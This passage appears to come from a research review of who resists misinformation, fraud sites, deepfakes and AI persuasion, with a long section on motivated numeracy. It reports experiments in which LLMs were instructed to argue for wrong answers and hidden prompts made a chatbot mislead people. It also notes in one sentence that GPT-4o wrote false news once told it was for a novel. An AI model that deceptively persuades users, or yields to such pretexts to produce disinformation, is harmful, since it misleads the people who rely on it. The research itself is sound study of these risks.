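The reflective reader is more accurate than the unreflective reader about all four kinds of headline, including false ones that favor their own party. But they are also more influenced by whether a headline favors their party, which reduces this advantage without cancelling it. They accept 80% of true headlines that favor their party and 66% of those that don't, a gap of 14 points, compared with 9 points for the unreflective reader. For false headlines, the gap is 8 points, compared with 6.

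One explanation is that reflective people use their ability to defend what they already believe. Another is that headlines favoring a person's own party are more familiar. Sultan and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and they advise caution because the effect is small and some large, representative studies have not found it. Eight of the experiments had no reflection scores, so the researchers filled in the average. They also used GPT-4 to classify the politics of the headlines, and its classifications agreed with earlier ones 88% of the time.

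Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, found that more reflective people were better at telling true claims from false ones but not clearly more biased towards their own side. In their first study, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines. In the second, 222 people, most of them British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Reflection correlated with discernment at 0.30 in the first study and 0.32 in the second, and hardly at all with a general leaning towards "true" or "false". Its correlation with bias towards one's own side was 0.11 in the first study and −0.12 in the second, neither clearly different from zero. Studies of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the meta-analysis.

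Reflection did not reduce partisan bias in either analysis, and Hubeny and colleagues found that this bias strongly predicted which false claims people believed. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (2026), a review of health research, concludes that partisan bias predicts susceptibility better than numeracy or cognitive reflection does. Researchers studying "motivated numeracy" make the stronger claim that skill with numbers can help partisans misread evidence.

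Results for self-reported traits were mixed. In the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues, actively open-minded thinking had correlations of 0.28 and 0.37 with discernment, about as strong as those for reflection. Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, has been less reliable. *Political affiliation or need for cognition?* (2025) examined American health posts one by one and found that people with a higher need for cognition were better at judging 35% of them. For half of the posts, neither need for cognition nor politics made a difference. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* (2026) notes that in some studies need for cognition has little or no consistent relationship with susceptibility after researchers account for general cognitive ability.

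### Fake websites and phishing emails

Fraud is a useful comparison because people rarely have a political reason to believe that a fake bank website is real, and they have more to lose from a mistake. Kelley, Hurley-Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical reasoning reduces internet fraud susceptibility*, showed people screenshots of real and fake versions of six websites, including Amazon, PayPal and Lloyds Bank. The fakes contained known warning signs. Participants rated each site from 1 (definitely real) to 7 (definitely fake), and the researchers measured discernment as the average rating of the fakes minus the average rating of the real sites.

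In a representative sample of 299 British adults, the average gap was 2.70 points. Reflection correlated with the gap at 0.18, and at 0.23 when the researchers combined this study with two others. Self-rated knowledge of the internet correlated with it at 0.40. Beyond knowledge, age and sex, reflection explained only about another 2% of the variation. Knowing what a suspicious web address looks like seems to help more than a general habit of checking one's first answer.

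Kelley and colleagues then tested 288 people who worked in information technology. They did better than the general sample, with an average gap of 3.58 points, but the correlation between reflection and their scores was only 0.10, not clearly different from zero. The researchers suggest that experts recognise fakes by trained intuition and so need to reason less. This is plausible, but their later results count against it. In another sample of 297 information technology workers, reflection predicted discernment about as strongly as it did among non-experts. Telling these workers to work accurately on the reflection problems did not improve their judgment. Expertise may weaken the advantage of reflective people, but these studies don't show that it removes that advantage.

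Memory may explain part of the advantage. In the last experiment, 608 people read 15 tips for spotting fake websites, such as checking the domain name and being wary of extreme discounts. They attempted three reflection problems, took a surprise memory test on the tips, and then judged the websites. People who solved more problems remembered more tips, and those who remembered more were better at spotting fakes, even after the researchers accounted for working memory and internet knowledge.

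Kelley and colleagues conclude that memory drives the link between reflection and fraud detection, but the effect they measured was small. The gap averaged 3.72 points in this experiment. For each extra problem a person solved, the effect through memory added 0.07 points to the gap if the person was told to read the tips accurately, and 0.02 points if told to read them quickly. The researchers measured how much people remembered but did not change it, so something else, such as interest in the task, could explain both better memory and better judgment.

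Studies also link analytic thinking to better detection of phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or clicking on harmful links. Kelley and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which people judged 18 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. Those with higher reflection scores were better at telling them apart, and two other teams had similar results. But these participants knew they were supposed to judge whether emails were genuine. Somebody clearing an inbox at work may never consider whether an email is genuine, and then being able to tell the difference doesn't help.

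### Falsehoods made with AI

People wrote nearly all the false headlines in these experiments. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026), which covers 27 European countries, notes that far fewer studies have examined how people respond to news written by AI. AI-written news seems at least as hard to judge. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged tweets. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

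There is little evidence about who is best at spotting such falsehoods, but researchers have tested whether familiarity with the subject helps. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, refused to write false news about South Africa until the researchers said that the articles were for a novel. South Africans were better than other participants at recognising true news about their country but worse at spotting the false articles, because they trusted the news more.

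Reflective thinking may help people less with detecting deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio made with AI) than with detecting false headlines. Readers can compare a headline's claim with what they know, but a fake photograph of an ordinary face makes no claim to check, so viewers have to notice a flaw in the image. *Is this real?* (2026) reports that people did no better than chance with deepfake faces in some studies and were right 60 to 65% of the time in others. They also tended to be overconfident. For videos, accuracy ranged from 58 to 89%.

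*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) tested whether some people were better at spotting a single deepfake video. Most participants failed. The chance of success rose by 3.3 percentage points with every ten years of age, but was not clearly related to confidence, heavy internet use or having heard of deepfakes. In *Under pressure*, a study from the University of Turku, people under time pressure correctly identified about 75% of real videos but only 48% of deepfakes, and hands-on experience mattered most. As with fake websites, specific experience may predict success better than general ability, but researchers have only begun to test this. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of experiments on the effects of deepfakes, found just 13 that examined psychological or social influences on them.

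### What a headline task leaves out

Judging a headline is much simpler than talking with a persuader. The participant sees one short claim, often with the name of the outlet that published it, and knows the task is to judge whether it is true. Sultan and colleagues found that naming the outlet raised discernment by 0.44, two-thirds of the difference in discernment between people with high and low reflection scores. By contrast, an LLM can state a figure without naming a source. It can also make dozens of claims in one conversation, most of them true, and a listener who checks the first few and finds them accurate may stop checking.

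Headline experiments also don't test how readers respond when their objections are answered. Suppose a reflective reader sees a claim that new bus lanes have doubled traffic accidents in a city, and rejects it because the increase seems too large. In a headline experiment, that is the right answer and the trial ends. In a conversation, an LLM can reply that the figure refers to a single junction, offer a smaller number for the whole city, and explain why drivers might find the lanes confusing. The new claims may be just as false, but they are more plausible because the LLM has adapted them to the reader's objection.

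## Identity-protective cognition: whether reasoning skill serves political loyalty

People check some claims harder than others. A supporter of gun control may search crime figures for a mistake if they show that a handgun ban increased crime, but accept them at a glance if they show that crime fell. If partisans use their reasoning skills selectively like this, the most skilled could also be the most one-sided. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues reported evidence of this from a well-known experiment on numeracy. Most later attempts to find the same pattern have failed, including one with more than twice as many participants.

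### Why a false belief can pay

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, wanted to explain why Americans disagree about facts that scientists have studied closely, such as whether human activity is warming the planet. He and his colleagues favor an explanation called identity-protective cognition, which holds that people reason towards the conclusions that mark membership of a group they value, usually without realising it. A competing explanation is that many people understand too little science and rely on gut feeling. If so, disagreement should shrink among people who are good with evidence.

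The argument for this is about incentives. A car dealer in a conservative town might wrongly believe that carbon emissions are harmless. His own vote and driving have almost no effect on the climate, so the mistake does him no harm he would notice. But if he started telling people that emissions are dangerous, his friends might trust him less and he might lose some customers. A teacher in a liberal city might run similar risks if she said that nuclear waste is easy to store safely. Each of them does better by believing what the neighbors believe, but a country where everyone does this will be slow to agree about real dangers.

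Anybody can adopt their group's opinion without understanding the evidence. Numerate people have the same reasons to fit in as anyone else, and they can also find support for their group's position in data that others can't follow. Kahan and colleagues therefore expected political disagreement to be widest among the most numerate.

Kahan and colleagues did not expect this on every subject. Few factual questions become signs of political loyalty. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, for example, and on such questions the researchers expect people who understand science better to reach better conclusions.

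The incentive argument also assumes that a mistake does little harm to the person who makes it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, note that vaccine scepticism seems to have become a badge of membership in some conservative American groups during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though it could lead to people's deaths. Group loyalty may therefore be stronger than a weighing of harms and benefits would suggest. A fraudulent investment usually creates no conflict between loyalty and accuracy, because the mistake is expensive and no group expects its members to make it.

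### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-problem numeracy test, which included the three original cognitive reflection problems. Each person then saw the results of one invented study. In one version, medical researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with a rash but not to others.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
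| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. Most people take one of two shortcuts with such a table. Some compare the numbers in the top row, see that far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and conclude that the cream works. But rashes often clear up without treatment. Others look down the first column and see that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107). But more than twice as many people used the cream. To find the answer, we have to compare the share of each group that got better:

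With the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8%

Without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6%

Patients were more likely to get better without the cream, so the data are evidence against it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream helped but seemed at first glance to do harm.

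The remaining participants saw the same four numbers, labeled as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise. The researchers again swapped the headings for some people, so the data supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. In the skin cream version, numeracy helped a great deal. About 75% of people who had solved at least seven of the nine test problems were right, and politics made no meaningful difference. In the handgun ban version, only 57% of these highly numerate people were right, and whether they were right depended heavily on their politics.

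The next table compares people who solved seven test problems with people of the same politics who solved three. It shows how many percentage points more likely the more numerate people were to read the handgun data correctly, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| | Correct answer suited the person's politics | Correct answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
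| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

Numeracy clearly helped partisans only when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the more numerate were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with a gap of 25 points (±10) for the less numerate.

Popular accounts tend to exaggerate this result. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote the journalist Ezra Klein's description of Kahan's findings: "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them". But even when the correct answer was unwelcome, the estimates put numerate participants slightly ahead of less numerate people with the same politics. Politics removed most of their advantage. The difference between the two gaps is also uncertain. It was 20 points, with a margin of ±16, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36.

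### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers have since used the same kind of table with many other topics. They usually find that people read the data more accurately when the correct answer suits their politics. They find much less often that this bias is stronger among numerate people.

Reviewers disagree about how many studies support Kahan. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four earlier supporting studies. One was by Kahan and Peters, with 1,596 participants, and another was by Nurse and Grant, who asked 504 Australians about climate change. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count only the Australian study as a success by an independent team, against six failures and three mixed results. The disagreement may be partly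 about terminology. Connor and colleagues say their experiment reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", but they mean only that people's politics affected their answers.

An early study by Ballarini and Sloman, which did not find Kahan's result, had just 55 participants and few conservatives. In emails that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog, Kahan complained to them that their sample was too small, and too uniform in numeracy and politics, to test his result. Ballarini agreed that these differences probably explained why they hadn't found it. Sloman conceded less, replying that each participant had solved more problems than in Kahan's study, and that the results were systematic and went in the opposite direction. Gelman thought Kahan was right to object to the word "replicate".

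Kahan's objection is a good one in general. Researchers can't learn much about what numeracy does if nearly all participants are highly numerate, and they need a large sample to detect a difference between two gaps. If numeracy really widens the partisan gap by 20 points, an exact repeat of the original study with 1,111 people would find a statistically significant result only about 70% of the time, judging by the original's margin of error. With 746 people, the chance would be about 50%.

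Connor and colleagues planned an experiment with 1,600 participants but ran out of money before reaching that number. Their participants, most of them British, read data on whether a stricter immigration policy had reduced radicalisation. Political outlook affected their answers, but the researchers found no sign that it affected numerate people more. Their estimates of the extra effect were close to zero but imprecise: −0.07 on one scale of political outlook and −0.04 on another, in log-odds, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.22. The average numeracy score was 5.4 out of seven, so many participants were near the top of the scale. Participants also had to spend ten minutes researching the subject beforehand, which may have changed how they reasoned. Kahan's objection therefore applies to much of this study.

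That argument is less convincing against a Swedish experiment by Lind and colleagues on refugees and crime, which had 1,015 participants, nearly as many as the original. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one comparison 69.3% of participants were right when the answer fitted their beliefs, compared with 50.5% when it didn't. But Lind and colleagues did not find a stronger bias among numerate people, and there were some signs of a weaker one. A defender of Kahan could still say that a Swedish result about refugees may not apply to American views on guns.

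Other results are harder to classify. Stagnaro and colleagues call the findings of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) mixed, while Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list the same study among those that did not find the effect. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about subjects such as masks and vaccines. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them, so there was no partisan bias for numeracy to strengthen. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, people did favor results that fitted their attitudes. Need for cognition made no difference to this bias, and the evidence on numeracy was inconclusive.

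Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to meet Kahan's objection. They recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel of the American population that one of the original authors had confirmed was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance, which matters because Tappin and Rand had already criticised Kahan's interpretation. Each participant read about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

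In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, so they did show political bias. But numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome answers (coefficient 0.110) as with welcome ones (0.111). Every participant saw a political topic, compared with about half in Kahan's experiment, so the margin of error for a comparable effect should be roughly ±8 points instead of ±16. Stagnaro and colleagues would therefore have been very unlikely to miss a 20-point effect.

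On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the pattern was reversed. The less numerate half of participants were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. The reversal was not statistically significant, and only about 470 people saw this topic, so the result does not show that numeracy reduces bias about guns. The results resembled Kahan's only on taxation, where they were not significant either.

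Kahan's reply about sample size and range doesn't answer this study. He could argue that American politics changed between 2013, when his team collected its data, and 2022, but that would make the effect specific to a particular time and subject rather than a general feature of how numerate people reason. The better-supported conclusion is that partisans at all levels of numeracy favor their own side, and that numerate people are more accurate whichever side the data support.

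### Prior beliefs can look like loyalty

Even when researchers do find bias, it may come from people's prior expectations rather than their political loyalty. Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they expect a handgun ban to do and in what they want it to do. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experiments like Kahan's don't separate these expectations from these preferences. A person who expects a ban to reduce crime has good reason to suspect a mistake in her arithmetic if her quick calculation shows the opposite.

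A short calculation shows how this could work. Let *a* be the chance that a person's sums are right, and let *p* be how confident she was beforehand that the table would show a fall in crime. If her sums suggest that crime rose, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the table really shows a rise:

P(rise) = *a*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

The figures below are invented. In every case, the person's sums suggest that the ban increased crime.

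| | Chance that the sums are right | Earlier confidence in a fall | Probability that the table shows a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, expects a fall | 70% | 80% | 37% |
| Less numerate, expects a rise | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| More numerate, expects a fall | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| More numerate, almost certain of a fall | 95% | 97% | 37% |

Nobody in this example wants a particular answer. Yet the two less numerate people will give opposite answers to the same problem, because one of them has reason to distrust her result. This would look like partisan bias to an experimenter.

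If people with different levels of numeracy hold equally firm beliefs, the bias should shrink as numeracy rises, because numerate people can trust their calculations more. For the bias to grow instead, as Kahan found, numerate people would have to hold firmer beliefs, perhaps because they have read more about the subject. Those beliefs would give them more reason to doubt a surprising result, even though they could trust their calculations more.

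Expectations do seem to have influenced Kahan's own participants. People with average numeracy and moderate political views were 26 points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when the data showed that it reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, but they suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban not to work.

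According to Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, Kahan's general answer to the objection is that group loyalty produces both the earlier belief and the biased reading of new evidence. That is possible, but the table experiment can't establish it, because a partisan's earlier belief might come from years of motivated reasoning or from a fair reading of the evidence she happened to see.

Stagnaro and colleagues asked people about their earlier beliefs and adjusted for them. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed, but the adjustment reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. Earlier beliefs therefore seem to explain a small part of the bias, though perhaps more than this drop suggests, because a short survey measures beliefs imperfectly. Numeracy did not change the effect of earlier beliefs either.

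The same problem affects surveys that find more polarisation among able people. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes one in which Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues followed 1,267 Americans between February and July 2020 and tested their numeracy and vocabulary. The most able may have used their skills to defend their party's view of the virus, or they may have followed the news more closely and learned that view sooner, as we would expect from Zaller's account of political awareness.

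### Where the motivation enters

Kahan defines motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight than it deserves in order to reach a favored conclusion. The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a different objection, that nobody in his explanation of the experiment does this.

Suppose a numerate supporter of gun control sees a table that supports the ban, but at first glance the ban seems to have increased crime. She doesn't like this, so she works out the percentages and finds that the ban reduced crime. Her politics gave her a reason to calculate, but she calculated correctly. If the table instead counts against the ban but seems at first glance to support it, she stops there and gets the answer wrong. She hasn't examined the evidence closely enough to know what it shows, so she hasn't twisted it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre say that this explanation contains motivation to reason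 but no motivated reasoning.

They also find a gap in Kahan's explanation. Numerate people often work out the percentages for the skin cream, where the answer poses no threat to their politics. So the absence of a threat can't be the whole reason they stop early when the handgun data look favorable. Perhaps they fear what a closer look would reveal, in which case they would be avoiding evidence, like someone who refuses to read an opponent's newspaper, rather than misjudging it.

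Doing the sums for partisans would help if they go wrong because they don't do the sums themselves, but not if they discount whatever they dislike. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in two experiments with invented data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants solved the problem once, then saw it again with some help. In the first experiment, with 974 British participants, an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the bias fell substantially when the researchers added the percentages to the data table.

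Much of the bias therefore seems to arise because people do not finish a tedious calculation and instead answer according to what they already believe. Knowing the method was not enough, perhaps because people still had to make the effort. Easier numbers helped less in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020), where people answered more accurately but the bias shrank only a little. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest this was because participants still had to realise that they needed proportions and work them out.

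### Two predictions about persuasion by AI

An LLM can do calculations for a listener, but it can also leave out the figures she would need to check them. For example, it might tell a supporter of gun control that crime fell in 223 cities with a handgun ban and in only 107 without one, without mentioning how many cities were in each group. Kahan's thesis leads to opposite predictions about such claims, depending on whether they favor the listener's side or the other side.

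Skilled partisans will probably resist arguments they dislike, because they have a reason to look for flaws and the ability to find them. Knowledge may also help them. Taber and Lodge, cited by Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, found more bias among politically knowledgeable people and attributed it to their having more counterarguments. But skilled partisans will probably accept arguments they like readily, because they have less reason to check them.

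The handgun experiment is relevant to both predictions because a quick look at the table always gave the wrong answer. This misleading impression favored a person's own side when the correct answer was unwelcome, and the other side when the correct answer suited their politics. We can therefore read the results as a test of who sees through a misleading statistic.

| Misleading statistic | Expected from Kahan's results | Expected from Stagnaro's results |
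|---|---|---|
| Favors the other side | Numeracy helps a lot | Numeracy helps |
| Favors the person's own side | Numeracy helps little or not at all | Numeracy helps equally |

Stagnaro's results are the stronger evidence, so numeracy probably gives some protection in both cases. But numerate partisans are still more likely to miss the flaw in a statistic when it favors their own side, much as reflective readers are still more inclined to believe headlines that favor their party.

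All this evidence is indirect, because nobody in these experiments tried to persuade the participants. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues are closer to a direct test, because GPT-4 mostly argued against people's existing views and still moved them slightly. But the researchers did not compare people of different ability, and they did not have GPT-4 try to strengthen opinions people already held, the case in which Kahan's thesis predicts the least protection.

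To test both predictions directly, researchers would have to measure participants' numeracy and then randomly assign each person to receive misleading arguments from an LLM either for or against their own side. If they tested only unwelcome arguments and found that numerate people moved less, they might conclude that numeracy protects people from manipulation, even though the same people might have accepted an equally misleading argument that flattered their side. This matters in practice because an LLM can often infer a user's politics from the conversation and present a false claim as good news for the user's party.

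## AI advice on questions that have a right answer

Some experiments test AI advice on questions like whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody in a canoe drops a rock into the pool. Because these questions have right answers, researchers can check whether people who resist an AI system's advice are resisting the bad advice in particular. The questions also avoid most of the party loyalty that complicates research on gun control. In these experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead. But the experiments don't show that these people were better at telling good advice from bad, and in one experiment they also consulted the AI system less often.

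### Advisors that were always, sometimes or never right

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which people answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor. The questions were hard enough that students in the first experiment got only 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing. In a pilot test, only 19% knew that the water level falls when a rock is moved from a canoe to the bottom of the water. The rock pushes aside its own weight of water when it is in the canoe, but only its own volume when it is on the bottom.

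The advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer in all, two, or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback.

The LLM advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The first three had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all undergraduates at one American university. The participants in the fourth were American adults recruited online, and 263 of them received advice, some from an LLM and some from another participant. The table shows how often people switched to an LLM's answer in the fifth conversation.

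| | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, questions people felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment, questions people felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment, questions people had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third experiment, questions people had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
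| Fourth experiment, questions people felt confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People with feedback relied less on an advisor that had been wrong. Matching reliance to an advisor's accuracy is called calibration, and people without feedback did not calibrate at all. In the second experiment, an LLM that had argued for four wrong answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had argued for four right ones. The unhelpful advisor's apparent advantage in the third experiment (48% against 38%) could easily be due to chance.

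Even with feedback, people did not fully match their trust to an advisor's accuracy. In the first experiment, 61% of people followed an advisor after learning that it had been wrong four times. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure of their answers, but Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 40% would have switched by chance.

Many participants noticed something was wrong. Those who followed the unhelpful advisor 61% of the time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of seven. In the second experiment, people who received no feedback thought the unhelpful advisor had made more errors than the helpful one, but followed both equally often. So asking people whether they trust an AI system may reveal little about whether they will act on its answers. Participants were also poor at working out why an advisor was wrong. After four false answers and feedback on each, they thought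 it about as likely that the advisor had made mistakes (5.7 out of seven) as that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

People relied heavily on the LLM from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisors. People needed clear evidence of the LLM's errors before they stopped relying on it.

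Outside a laboratory, such evidence is often missing or late. Someone who asks a chatbot how to improve a job application may never learn whether the advice was good, because employers reject applications for many reasons. But these experiments consisted of five short conversations in one sitting, and participants earned nothing for being right. People who use the same system for months, with money at stake, might learn more about its weaknesses.

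### Confidence mostly protects people who are right

Jones and colleagues also pooled the conversations in which the truth of the advice was unrelated to the advisor's record. In these conversations, LLMs persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when the LLM's answer was true and 71% when it was false.

The size of this gap depended on how confident people had been. The next table gives the estimated chance that an LLM would change somebody's answer.

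| | 50% confident beforehand | 90% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right, LLM argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Person was wrong, LLM argued for the right answer | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made people who were right much harder to mislead but people who were wrong only slightly harder to correct, and that second effect could be due to chance. One explanation for this discernment is that people who are confident and right often have a good reason for their answer, which still looks good after an argument, whereas the reasons of people who are confident and wrong tend to look weak. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a hint claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no argument. They were no more likely to accept true hints than false ones, so the exchange of arguments seems to have mattered.

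This protection is limited, since the estimates imply that an LLM would talk most people out of a right answer even when they were 90% confident in it. People also cannot tell from their confidence alone whether they are right, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. That figure is probably higher than it would be for everyday questions, because the researchers chose problems that people tend to get wrong.

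Some people may have kept their right answers because the LLM conceded. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so it fills half the jar on day 9. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had also conceded in 4.6% of its false arguments on the questions they kept. A persistent user could sometimes get the older model to admit it was wrong, but may have less success with newer ones.

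### Need for cognition and self-rated expertise

The first three experiments ended with a questionnaire about traits that might make people easy to persuade. Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, was the trait most clearly associated with resistance. People one standard deviation above average on this trait were 3.9 percentage points less likely than average to switch to the advisor's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards it. For comparison, in the third experiment a conversation persuaded 42% of people and a bare hint persuaded 17%, a difference of 25 points.

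The result is fairly fragile. Jones and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and they tested ten traits, which made it more likely that one would look important by chance. After they corrected for the number of traits, the result for changes in confidence was still statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the result for switching answers narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.054). Both results were in the same direction, so together they weakly support a small effect.

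The timing of the questionnaire is another problem. After the conversations, participants rated how much they enjoy thinking, and those who had just given in several times might have rated themselves lower. Also, no group answered the questions twice without advice. People with a high need for cognition may simply be less likely to change an answer when asked again, whether or not an advisor has tried to persuade them.

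Even if a high need for cognition does reduce persuasion, it may not help people tell true answers from false ones, because they may have resisted both equally. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was true, but did not report whether need for cognition reduced persuasion more when the advice was false.

Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who claimed more expertise in a subject gave more accurate answers before they received advice, but were no better at resisting persuasion. In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may be less useful for resisting persuasion than a willingness to think carefully.

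That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts. The ratings were also a poor guide to what people knew, since initial accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points with each unit of self-rated expertise. For example, a student who has taken two physics courses may still get the canoe problem wrong. People who were confident and right did resist false advice better, which suggests that knowing the answer to a particular question protects people even if rating themselves as experts does not.

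### Trick problems with a chatbot at hand

Participants in those experiments had to talk with the advisor, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to ask for help. In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven cognitive reflection problems. A third worked alone, and the rest had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation.

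People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

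The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so the figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, this fall of about 14 points came entirely from the 52.8% of problems on which they did, and seeing a wrong answer cut their chance of being right by about 27 points.

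Shaw and Nave used a two-minute test to measure fluid intelligence and questionnaires to measure need for cognition and trust in AI. The table shows odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the behavior was more likely in people who scored higher on the trait, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely.

| | Consulted the chatbot | Followed a wrong answer after consulting | Gave the right answer when the chatbot was wrong |
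|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (0.48 to 1.02) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.44) | 1.96 (1.33 to 2.88) |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.51) | 1.86 (1.26 to 2.75) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14 to 2.35) | 3.47 (1.79 to 6.73) | 0.36 (0.24 to 0.54) |

These differences are large. If someone has an 80% chance of following a wrong answer, an otherwise similar person one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence would have about a 48% chance, and an otherwise similar person one standard deviation higher in trust in AI would have about a 93% chance. The traits were only weakly related, so an intelligent person can still be very trusting of AI.

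Fluid intelligence and need for cognition seem to have helped in different ways. People with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to accept a wrong answer after seeing it. People with a high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. The interval for that result is wide, so need for cognition may still have some effect on how people judge the answers. Consulting the chatbot less means seeing fewer of its right answers as well as fewer of its wrong ones.

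The result for fluid intelligence comes closer to showing discernment, but intelligent people also solve more reflection problems without help. Many of them may have worked out the right answer and seen that the chatbot's was different. They might be no better than others at judging its answer to a question they couldn't solve. Participants also chose whether to consult the chatbot, which makes it harder to compare how those who did treated its answers.

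### Money and feedback

Wrong answers from the chatbot reduced accuracy in all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, which had 1,372 participants in total. In a later experiment, they paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each problem, to test whether people accept bad advice because they have no reason to care. Payment and feedback improved performance and may have made participants somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers, but wrong answers still reduced accuracy.

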